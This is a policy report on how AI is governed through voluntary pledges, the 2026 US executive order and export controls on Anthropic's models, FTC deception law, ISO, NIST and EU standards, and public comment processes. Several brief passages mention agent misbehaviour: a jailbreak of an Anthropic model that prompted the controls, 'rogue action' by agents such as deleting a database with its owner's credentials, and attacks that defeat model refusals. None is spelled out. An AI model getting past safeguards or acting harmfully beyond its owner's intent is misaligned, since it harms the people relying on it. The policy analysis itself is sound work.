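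In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It openly dropped that firm commitment in version 3, published in February 2026. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful rivals carried on, the world might end up less safe. It had also hoped that governments would turn such policies into binding rules, but most had not.

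That argument may be right, but it is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a pledge. A promise to stop is useful only when a company has a strong reason to continue, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as competition strengthened that reason. OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It attached conditions, including that it publicly admit to making the adjustment. Both companies were fairly open about these changes, which has some value, but a government that relied on the original promises would have had no say in either revision.

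### The voluntary review and the export controls

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, asks developers to give the government 30 days of early access to the model itself, rather than a statement about it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers who take part also help choose the trusted partners that get a covered model next. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. Some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves drugs, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously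 Shelved AI Executive Order*. The signed order rules out that approach by stating that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

Officials presented the finished framework to a group of large companies at the White House in early August and did not plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of its contents, based on accounts from people familiar with the process. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but one person familiar with the briefing said neither phrase had a clear definition. Companies are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and their own staff would have limited access during the review. This might restrict companies' internal use of the models, which most AI rules don't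 cover.

The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This would spare their developers the review, but smaller and open-source labs fear losing business. Customers may come to prefer models that the government has reviewed, and these labs may be unable to submit theirs or not know how. In September, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Public Citizen, asked the president to publish the framework. In their letter, posted by the policy group ARI (2026), they accept that some details may need to stay secret, but warn that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

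Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the arrangement to Nolan as a "de facto licensing regime". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) makes a milder prediction: when most large companies join a voluntary scheme, it tends to become the level of care that everyone expects. The export controls of June 2026 are the best available test of these claims because they affected a company that had already cooperated.

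Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, on 9 June. It had worked with the US government and others to test those safeguards in the preceding weeks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Three days after the launch, the US government issued an export control directive that imposed a licence requirement and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026).

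A jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, triggered the export controls after Amazon reported it to the government, according to Gold (2026) in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Anthropic answered that the method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The administration blamed the company's response, and a senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the concerns had damaged trust, Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The public record does not settle which side was right about the danger.

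The US government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models on 30 June. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a letter saying that Anthropic had agreed in return to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. These commitments are formally voluntary, but Anthropic made them while two of its most advanced products were under a licence requirement.

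The June order's refusal of licensing did not prevent any of this, because it applies only to what that section of the order authorises, and the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export control statute. It is doubtful that the statute extends this far. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. An Anthropic customer sued to overturn the directive. If a court rejected the department's reading, the government would lose much of its leverage.

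"Voluntary only in form" is too strong as a general description. The government did not impose the controls as a penalty for refusing a review, and the framework did not yet exist. But the episode made refusal look dangerous for a large developer with closed models and foreign customers, as OpenAI's agreement to limit GPT-5.6 suggests. It also weakened the case for cooperating, since Anthropic had taken part in testing and lost its models anyway. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Such a law would bind developers more tightly than the order does, but developers would be able to read its terms.

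### When a broken pledge is deception

Under its 1983 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken pledge as deceptive only if the pledge was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their choices. The commission does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

A company is in serious legal trouble if it falsely tells customers that an independent auditor has tested its controls, but a slogan such as "we value safety" is too vague to be punished as deceptive. Promises about future conduct fall in between. The commission's case is strongest when a company leaves a specific promise on its website while breaking it. The case is weak when the company announces a change before acting on it, as Anthropic did with its scaling policy. Deception law therefore discourages companies from secretly breaking their pledges much more than from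 openly weakening them.

A claim must also matter to consumers. A business that buys a model for its staff may well care whether the developer tests for data leaks. It is harder to show that a promise to guard against biological weapons affected anyone's decision to subscribe to a chatbot, although the commission generally presumes that express claims matter. Showing that a promise mattered is harder still when it concerns a model that never leaves the company, because no customer uses that model.

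The Federal Trade Commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook settled charges over broken privacy promises in 2012, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. The penalty was far larger than any US state AI law allows, but it came seven years after the settlement and only after a second offence. The commission has already shown interest in AI developers by sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI.

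### What pledges are good for

Speed is the usual argument for pledges, and the record supports it. The White House obtained its first commitments in 2023, more than two years before California's law took effect, and the accord of September 2026 came within months of the agent incidents that prompted it. Pledges also let companies try several ways of meeting a goal, while a legislature that knows less about the technology might require a bad one. Wang and colleagues add that a voluntary approach lets a company pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk, and apply one policy in countries with different laws.

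Pledges can also serve as drafts for legislation. Companies pledged in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before California made this a legal duty and the EU included it in its code of practice. By then, lawmakers could read a dozen existing frameworks and see which parts companies were able to write. The four layers of the 2026 accord may also become law, provided that someone first defines an independent audit.

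A pledge risks replacing the law it was supposed to prepare for. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, treated the accord as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility, while Amodei signed it as a first step. Wang and colleagues warn that a pledge can also make a company appear to have acted when it has changed nothing. Without monitoring, the public may not find out for years.

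The companies that made image or audio models kept the 2023 promise to label AI-generated content better than they kept any other. Many of them followed the technical standards of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, and six of the eight sat on its steering committee. The standards helped by defining compliance in a way that outsiders could check by examining a file. The pledge also set a goal for securing model weights, but nobody had agreed how much security was enough.

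## Technical standards for AI and how they gain legal force

Laws and contracts mostly refer to technical standards from formal standards bodies, which work more slowly than industry coalitions and have rules about who takes part.

### How a committee writes a standard

ISO and IEC each have one member per country, such as the British Standards Institution for the UK. A company that wants an international standard has to persuade a national member or another eligible body to propose it. The countries on the relevant committee then vote on whether to start work, and several must promise to send experts. For AI, that committee is SC 42, which ISO and IEC set up in 2017.

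National members nominate the experts who write the draft. They are supposed to act as individuals, not as company delegates, but ISO does not pay them. Their employers usually cover their time and travel, which favours large companies over charities and universities.

The draft circulates for comment, and the experts work through the objections until they reach consensus. ISO defines consensus as the point when no important interest still firmly opposes the text on a matter of substance. Unanimity is not required, so one company cannot block a standard by refusing to give way, but the committee's leaders have to judge when opposition is broad enough to matter.

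Countries then vote on the nearly finished text. It passes if at least two-thirds of the countries active in the committee vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. For example, if 30 active countries and 10 others vote, the text needs at least 20 yes votes from the 30 and no more than 10 no votes from all 40. If the committee makes technical changes after this vote, countries vote again. ISO estimates that a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication.

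### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, so it sets no limits on what a model may do. An organisation that follows it must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit itself and fix the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from. The organisation may leave out a control if it explains why.

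A company seeking ISO certification hires a certification body, since ISO does not issue certificates. The body's auditors read the company's documents, interview staff and check a sample of records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly follow-up audits. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, whose chief executive has since asked for rules on AI auditors' independence.

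A certificate shows that the auditors found a working management system that met the standard, within the scope printed on the certificate. It does not show that a model is safe, or even that the auditors tested one. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. For example, two developers might measure how often a jailbreak defeats their safeguards, and one might refuse to release a model above 1 percent while the other accepts 20 percent. Both can hold the certificate if each follows its own documented procedure. Because of the limit on scope, a certificate for a company's cloud service is no evidence about models that only its staff use.

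### NIST's framework and its zero drafts

In the United States, the most widely cited guidance is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which Congress ordered. The framework has no certification scheme, and it divides risk management into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out what a system is for and whom it could harm), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (act on the results).

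NIST held workshops and published two drafts of its AI Risk Management Framework for comment, then settled the text itself without a ballot. This was quicker than working through a committee, but it left the framework more exposed to politics. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, whereas a government that wants to change an ISO standard has to persuade other countries.

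NIST is trying to combine its own drafting process with the authority of a standards committee. In its "zero drafts" project, which began in March 2025, the agency proposes topics, collects public input, writes a draft and revises it after further comments. It then submits the draft to a private standards body as a proposal for a voluntary consensus standard. People who cannot attend years of committee meetings can contribute by email. The standards body can still change or reject the draft.

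The project has not been fast so far. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that NIST released its first full zero draft, on public documentation for models and datasets, in July 2026, sixteen months after the launch, and took comments until mid-September. The other pilot draft, on testing and evaluation, was still an outline that July, although NIST (2025) had asked for comments on it by September 2025. Once a zero draft reaches a standards body, it must still go through the ordinary procedure. A thorough draft may well shorten that procedure, but none has gone through it yet, so for now the zero draft is an extra stage.

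### How a voluntary document comes to bind

If a buyer writes a standard into a contract, a supplier that ignores it is in breach. Large customers often ask for ISO certificates before they will consider a bid. A 1995 statute also directs US agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of their own where practical. A standard written by a private committee can therefore be used in federal purchasing without Congress debating it.

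Insurers can likewise make a standard a condition of cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use ready-made policy wording that excludes harm from generative AI, so a company may have to qualify for protection it used to get automatically. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, wrote its own standard for AI agents and links insurance to audits against it. Boiler insurers used a similar method in the nineteenth century. But insurers need loss records to price a risk, and they have none for a catastrophe caused by a frontier model.

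Courts can give a standard legal force after an accident. In a negligence case, the court decides whether the company took reasonable care, and a recognised standard is evidence, though rarely conclusive, of what careful companies do. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can lag behind what prudence requires.

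A court would have some common practice in frontier AI to start from. CSIS compared nine state bills, codes and pledges and found four measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. A developer that took none of these measures would have trouble arguing that it took ordinary care. If a developer carried out all four badly, it could still point to its documents, and the court would need expert witnesses to recognize that the work was poor.

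Some statutes set out in advance how following a standard can protect a company. The Texas AI law in force since January 2026 protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, provided it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Colorado's AI act, as first passed in 2024, offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation while following the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Such laws give small companies a clear standard to meet and reward them for looking for problems. But if the named standard covers only management, a company can earn legal protection through good procedures while its model remains unsafe. The word "substantially" in the Texas law gives courts some room to address this.

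Lawmakers can also make a standard compulsory, as Congress did in 2008 with ASTM F963, a previously voluntary American standard for toy safety. A law that names one edition doesn't keep up with later revisions, which would be a serious defect in AI, but a law that adopts whatever edition is current gives a private body the power to change the law. Congress compromised on toys by making a revised edition mandatory after 180 days unless the consumer safety regulator rejects it.

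### The European standards that came late

The EU's AI Act relies on harmonised standards more heavily than any American law relies on NIST. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten topics concerning high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, took on the work.

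JTC 21 could not just adopt the existing international texts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which renewed the request, allows the use of an ISO or IEC standard only if it is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, while the Act protects the people whom a particular product might harm. The committee therefore wrote a new standard for quality management, EN 18286. Its path shows how long one document can take:

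| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards on ten topics by April 2025 |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report significant delays |
| June 2025 | The Commission renews the request, with a deadline of 31 August 2025 |
| 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | National members comment and vote on the draft of EN 18286 |
| 11 June 2026 | The formal approval vote closes |
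| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt and publish EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission cites it in the Official Journal |

The last step, citation in the Official Journal, gives the standard its legal force. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials first check whether a published standard accurately reflects the law, and only the citation brings the presumption of conformity. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records the citation three months after adoption. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) declares that the standard "changes everything", which seems overstated because it covers only one topic out of ten. The standard helps a company meet its duty under Article 17 of the Act to run a quality management system, but it does not settle how accurate or robust the product must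 be.

The other standards were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so it will probably need another extension.

These delays led the EU to change the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets later, fixed dates for the high-risk duties. The Commission had proposed tying their start to the standards, but Parliament and the member states dropped that plan. Systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring must comply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a year later. Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament's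 *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have begun.

In the regulation's preamble, the European Union attributes the postponement partly to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. It also explains that a high-risk system on the market before its new compliance date can stay there without meeting the duties until its design changes significantly. The delay will therefore affect some products for much longer than sixteen months.

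Fixed dates are the better choice because, under the original proposal, experts whose employers preferred a later start could have helped to postpone the law by failing to agree. As Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* points out, however, the duties now apply even if the standards are not ready. Companies would then have to prove compliance by their own means. The Commission could also write "common specifications", which the Act allows as a substitute when standards are missing or inadequate.

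CEN and CENELEC reject some of the blame for slow standards. Their *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* puts the average time for a harmonised standard at 6.1 years in 2024, and attributes about half of that to the Commission. Preparing the request took 1.7 years, drafting took at least 3.1, and publication and citation took 1.2. EN 18286 was quick by comparison, taking about 3.4 years from request to citation, when drafting, publication and citation alone normally take at least 4.3. The Act's original timetable depended on JTC 21 working far faster than such committees do.

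The same figures are evidence that Europe would not have saved time by starting from international standards. Harmonised standards based on ISO or IEC work took 4.4 years to draft, compared with 3.1 years for those written in Europe. Among standards with no legal role, those based on international work took 2.7 years and those written in Europe took 2.6. The extra time seems to come from fitting an international text to a European law.

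In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC let JTC 21 skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier enquiry had gone well. They said in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that they would deal with any remaining comments in the next version. The catalogue entry for EN 18286, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), still lists a final vote, so the change does not appear to have helped the first standard.

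The Commission proposed a broader reform in October 2026. It would set binding deadlines and, as Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) describes, let the Commission send some requests to other standards bodies. The aim is to cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four. Parliament and the member states have yet to approve the reform. Even if a standard took only four years, one requested in December 2026 would arrive at the end of 2030.

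### The code of practice as a faster substitute

None of the ten topics covers general-purpose models. The Act also allows harmonised standards for these models, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any, and frontier developers have a code of practice instead.

The European AI Office began drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in September 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, ran four working groups and published three drafts for comment. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, two months late but less than ten months after the opening meeting. The chairs could move this fast because they wrote the text themselves and had to listen to the participants but did not need their consensus or a vote of national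 members.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most powerful models. A company that signs it must write a safety framework, assess four main risks (biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation) and send the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release. The company must also report serious incidents within set deadlines.

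About two dozen companies had signed the whole code by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It must still comply with the Act, which binds every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU.

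Signing the code gives a company useful but limited benefits. The company may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, and the AI Office has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code. In setting a fine, the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account. Signatories also had an informal one-year grace period before enforcement began in August 2026. They do not get a presumption of conformity. The Digital Omnibus confirmed this and removed the Commission's power to give a code formal validity across the EU.

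The code also affects companies that reject it. The Commission expects non-signatories to explain how they comply, for example by comparing their own measures with those in the code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. In practice this resembles comply-or-explain. Meta, a non-signatory, can choose other methods, but the AI Office has one detailed account of good practice to compare them with, and Meta's competitors have agreed to it.

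### Objections to committee-made rules

Critics object to who writes these texts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined JTC 21 in January 2025 and found that companies and consultancies made up more than half of its 143 members. The European Commission (2025) replied that fundamental-rights experts play a much larger part than in other product safety work, and named the trade union confederation ETUC, the consumer body ANEC and the children's rights group 5Rights. These groups can comment on drafts, but only national members vote, as Smith makes clear in describing the enquiry on EN 18286 (*prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*). But writing a standard also requires people who know how developers build AI, and most of them work for companies.

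Outsiders have had little chance to judge the balance. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, takes up a complaint that the public cannot see JTC 21's agendas, minutes or membership. According to the Ombudsman, the Commission had refused to release the minutes, citing data protection and copyright. These are weak grounds for secrecy about a text with legal effects, since officials could remove names and publish the arguments. In November 2026, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* announced a formal request for more openness.

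Many finished standards are also behind a paywall. ISO/IEC 42001 costs around 200 Swiss francs, and standards bodies say that sales pay for their work. That is a fair reason to charge for a purely voluntary document, but a poor one when the text helps define legal compliance. In March 2024 the EU's highest court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards (Euronews, 2024), though a right to request a document falls short of free publication. The October 2026 reform would put standards developed under EU law into free repositories, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*.

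A deeper problem is that the standards finished first are about process. ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 both cover management, and NIST's planned draft on testing will not focus on specific test methods. Deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release requires a test and a pass mark. The Commission asked JTC 21 for "objectively verifiable criteria" and test methods, but the standards on accuracy and robustness, where these matter most, are among those still unfinished.

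Starting with process is defensible because a pass mark based on the models of 2023 would be useless for those of 2026, while a duty to test, record the results and act on them would still make sense. Such a duty also gives inspectors something to examine. But this defence holds only if somebody eventually sets the pass marks, which each company currently sets for itself.

It may also be too early to write some of these rules. The Commission's request defines the "state of the art" as what the field accepts as good practice. That definition suits lifts and toys better than frontier AI, where experts still disagree about how to test for the worst dangers. A standard written now could fix a mediocre method in place and protect the companies that use it. But while standards are delayed, developers will keep releasing models and judging them by private criteria. The code of practice handles this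 better than a harmonised standard would. It requires companies to keep up with the state of the art without listing every test, and the AI Office can have it revised without a new round of national ballots.

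## Open calls for evidence and comment

An open call lets people send the government useful knowledge about AI without sitting on a standards committee, which most of them will never do. Calls for technical designs, such as NIST's encryption competitions, end with a winner, but after a call for evidence and comment, officials have to decide what to do with the submissions.

### How a call runs

CAISI followed the usual pattern in its call on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published on 8 January, contained 24 questions under five headings and allowed 60 days for answers. CAISI asked developers, users and security researchers for concrete examples and case studies. It excluded some subjects, such as the use of agents to carry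 out cyberattacks. Respondents submitted their answers through a government website, which publishes them.

Staff then sort the answers. They can read every answer to a small call, but *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) mentions an air-quality rule that drew 700,000 comments. Agencies facing such numbers typically set aside form letters, group the rest by issue and look for data or legal arguments that are new to them. The paper proposes that agencies use AI for the grouping and that they disclose how much weight they give each kind of comment. A form letter would then count as a sign of public interest but not as technical evidence.

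CAISI promised to consider all relevant comments but said only that they "may inform" its work, and it did not have to answer any of them. By contrast, a 1946 statute requires an agency drafting a binding regulation to publish the draft, invite comments and consider them. Courts also expect the agency to answer significant objections when it issues the final rule, and a judge can strike the rule down if the agency ignores one.

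| Form of call | What the government wants | Usual time to answer | Must it respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information (RFI) | Evidence and ideas, usually before it has a draft | Whatever the agency sets, often one or two months | No |
| Notice-and-comment | Objections to a draft US regulation | Often 30 to 60 days | Yes, to significant points |
| EU consultation | Views on a planned law or policy, often through a questionnaire | Normally 12 weeks under the Commission's 2021 guidelines | It publishes a summary, but contributors have no right to a reply |
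| Standing invitation | Reports from companies or the public | No final deadline | No |

### What the AI calls returned

The White House's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan drew by far the largest response. The request was dated 6 February 2025 and closed on 15 March. NITRD (2025), the federal office that coordinates computing research, has posted 10,068 responses. *AI in every home*, an analysis by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, counted 755 from organisations and more than 9,000 from individuals.

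CAISI's call on agents drew more than 930 submissions, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted only a little over 80 as substantive. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied three earlier calls in Australia, Colombia and the United States.

| Call | Open for | Submissions | Who answered |
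|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, responsible AI, 2023 | 64 days | 510 | Individuals wrote 36 percent of the 447 published |
| Colombia, AI roadmap, 2024 | 8 days | 73 | Academics wrote 58 percent |
| US, open-weight models, 2024 | 36 days | 326 | Individuals wrote 74 percent |
| US, AI Action Plan, 2025 | 37 days | 10,068 | Organisations wrote under 8 percent |
| US, agent security, 2026 | 60 days | Over 930 | The substantive answers came largely from technology companies and trade associations |

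Nearly all of the individuals who commented on the Action Plan were worried about copyright, but the plan does not mention it. The plan matches more of what organisations requested. Many had asked for AI education, more power for data centres and cooperation between government and industry, and the plan includes all three. It leaves out two other common requests, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses, and gives priority to subjects that few organisations had raised, such as "woke AI". IAPP's comparison cannot establish that the comments caused the matches, since the president had already signed orders on AI education before the plan appeared.

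Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments they studied was truly responsive. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the call closed, without changing the draft's structure or content. The US agency reported that it had asked for comments but did not show how they had affected its conclusions. The verdict seems harsh on Australia, which matched public concerns to planned measures and set up a temporary expert group after commenters asked for specialised oversight. Aaronson and Moreno also object that less than 1 percent of each population took part, but a call for evidence, unlike a referendum, can succeed if it draws one good objection.

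Among the responses to CAISI's call, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) put "rogue action", meaning unintended or harmful behaviour by the agent itself, first among its four main concerns. As Wallsten and Oh Lam note, Anthropic and Microsoft both pointed out that existing federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Those definitions assume that someone acted without permission, but an agent that deletes a database using its owner's password had permission to access it. The companies raised this in March 2026, months before the agent break-ins that prompted the White House accord came to light.

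Other respondents disputed that a well-trained model can be relied on to refuse malicious instructions. Two think tanks cited attacks that beat such defences more than 90 percent of the time. The Frontier Model Forum and the AI search company Perplexity were among those who wanted at least one control outside the model, where instructions to the model cannot override it. CAISI's own summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), records wide agreement that agents create new threats and that ordinary cybersecurity practices need adapting.

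### Whose comments change the rules

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether business gets more from commenting than everyone else. Golden (1998) examined eleven US regulations and found no undue business influence. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that agencies changed final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction of other groups. The effect grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

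That finding has several possible explanations. Businesses may send better information, threaten more credible lawsuits, or ask for things the agency already meant to do. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) also reviews later research that complicates the finding. Love (2026) analysed 854 federal rules and found that in about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no related change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, which helps to defend the rule in court. So businesses may get more answers than other commenters without getting more of what they want. All of this evidence concerns draft regulations, where agencies have to respond to comments. Nobody has shown how much influence a comment has in an RFI, where agencies don't have to respond.

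Tran and colleagues studied the evidence that commenters supplied in 40 US calls related to AI. From 13,698 comments, they kept 2,664 after removing short ones, duplicates and some other files. Individuals had written most of the short comments. The researchers then used AI models to extract and classify the sources each comment cited.

For comments of equal length, civil society groups, universities, governments and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, although there was reason to expect that companies would overwhelm officials with technical material. Universities cited research papers about eight times as often as businesses did. Just over half of the organisations cited their own work, but 38 of them, from universities and civil society as well as industry, accounted for 55 percent of these self-citations.

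Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone do not let industry capture AI regulation through information. This is reasonable within limits, but a citation count misses what companies know best. A developer's account of how its own agents fail may be more useful to CAISI than 50 references, yet it would not raise the count. The researchers also describe civil society groups as "honest brokers" because these groups cite many kinds of source. Advocates can do that too, and the study did not record which policies each comment supported.

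Wallsten and Oh Lam identify a more specific commercial interest in the agent filings. Several companies want every agent to carry a verifiable digital identity, and some propose their own system as the basis. If NIST picked one of these systems, its owner would gain a lasting advantage. Only one respondent, a trade association for app developers, directly warned that guidance written with giant companies in mind could shut out small ones.

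Open calls are also easy to flood with fake comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. *Fake Comments* (2021), a report by New York's attorney general, found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had funded a $4.2 million campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, most of them in the names of people who had never agreed. The investigators found no evidence that the companies knew of the fraud. A 19-year-old student submitted 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

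The fake comments probably did not decide the matter, because comments are not votes and the commission's chairman had proposed the repeal before most of them arrived. Genuine opinion did not decide it either, since the repeal went ahead despite opposition. In *Filtering Out the Bots* (2018), Ryan Singel of Stanford isolated about 800,000 comments with unique wording and found that 99.7 percent opposed the repeal.

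Fraudulent comments make useful ones harder to find, and AI will make the fraud harder to detect. Tran and colleagues removed comments whose text was more than 90 percent alike. In one pair they print, an animation artist and the owner of a small animation business both begin by describing themselves as "an everyday American", then make the same complaint about copyright in almost the same words. Those could well be two real people using a campaign's template. A language model, however, can write a million fake comments that share no sentences, and this kind of filter would pass them all.

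### Company reports by invitation

The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework is the most ambitious standing invitation for AI companies to report on their work. The G7 governments began the process at their 2023 summit in Hiroshima and agreed a voluntary code of conduct with eleven actions for developers. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, launched a questionnaire based on the code. It publishes companies' answers online and encourages them to update their answers every year.

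The questionnaire's 39 questions, in seven sections, cover how a company identifies risks, secures its systems, informs users, governs itself and handles incidents, labels AI-generated content, funds safety research and serves wider human interests. Unlike a safety pledge, the framework has the same questions for every company. Hersey (2025), in *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*, quotes a vice-president of the developer Cohere who thought this was its most interesting feature. Hersey reported at the launch that companies' answers would be directly comparable.

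*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution study, draws on all 24 reports filed under the framework by late November 2025, a survey of 110 people who work on AI, and interviews with some of those involved. Japanese organisations filed nine of the reports and American organisations filed seven. Canada and Germany supplied two each, and the other four came from South Korea, Romania, Israel and Denmark. Eighteen of the filers were large companies, and three had fewer than ten employees. Chinese developers could not take part, because the framework is open only to organisations in countries that belong to the OECD or a related AI partnership, or have adopted the OECD's AI principles.

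The OECD set no format or page limit, so the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen companies described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on a single model. Some wrote as AI developers and others as AI users. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, which companies can change later without updating their reports.

Many of the questions could also be answered without much detail, because a company asked whether it does something can say yes and add a paragraph about its commitment to doing it. Bogen and colleagues found that companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other results, and that most did not distinguish current practices from plans. Some developers under the closest public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller companies and referred to their own published policies instead.

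Filling in the questionnaire still helped companies work out who was responsible for what and notice gaps. Readers also learned that telecoms operators and IT firms mostly handle AI through their existing risk procedures and focus little on the dangers of frontier models. But a careful company gains little from filing if readers cannot tell its report from a careless competitor's, and careless companies have a strong incentive to oppose a format that would expose them. When researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed scoring or ranking the reports, companies objected. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the framework filed a report.

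### What respondents leave out

The main weakness of an open call is that respondents may not be candid. CAISI asked for case studies but said it would post every relevant answer without redaction, and it warned respondents to leave out confidential business information. A company with an instructive failure to report therefore had good reason not to mention it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* summarised the comments on its draft without naming who had made them. This may have encouraged frankness, but it prevented readers from checking whose interests lay behind each point. Neither approach obliges anyone to admit a failure, and officials seldom have the means to check what they receive.

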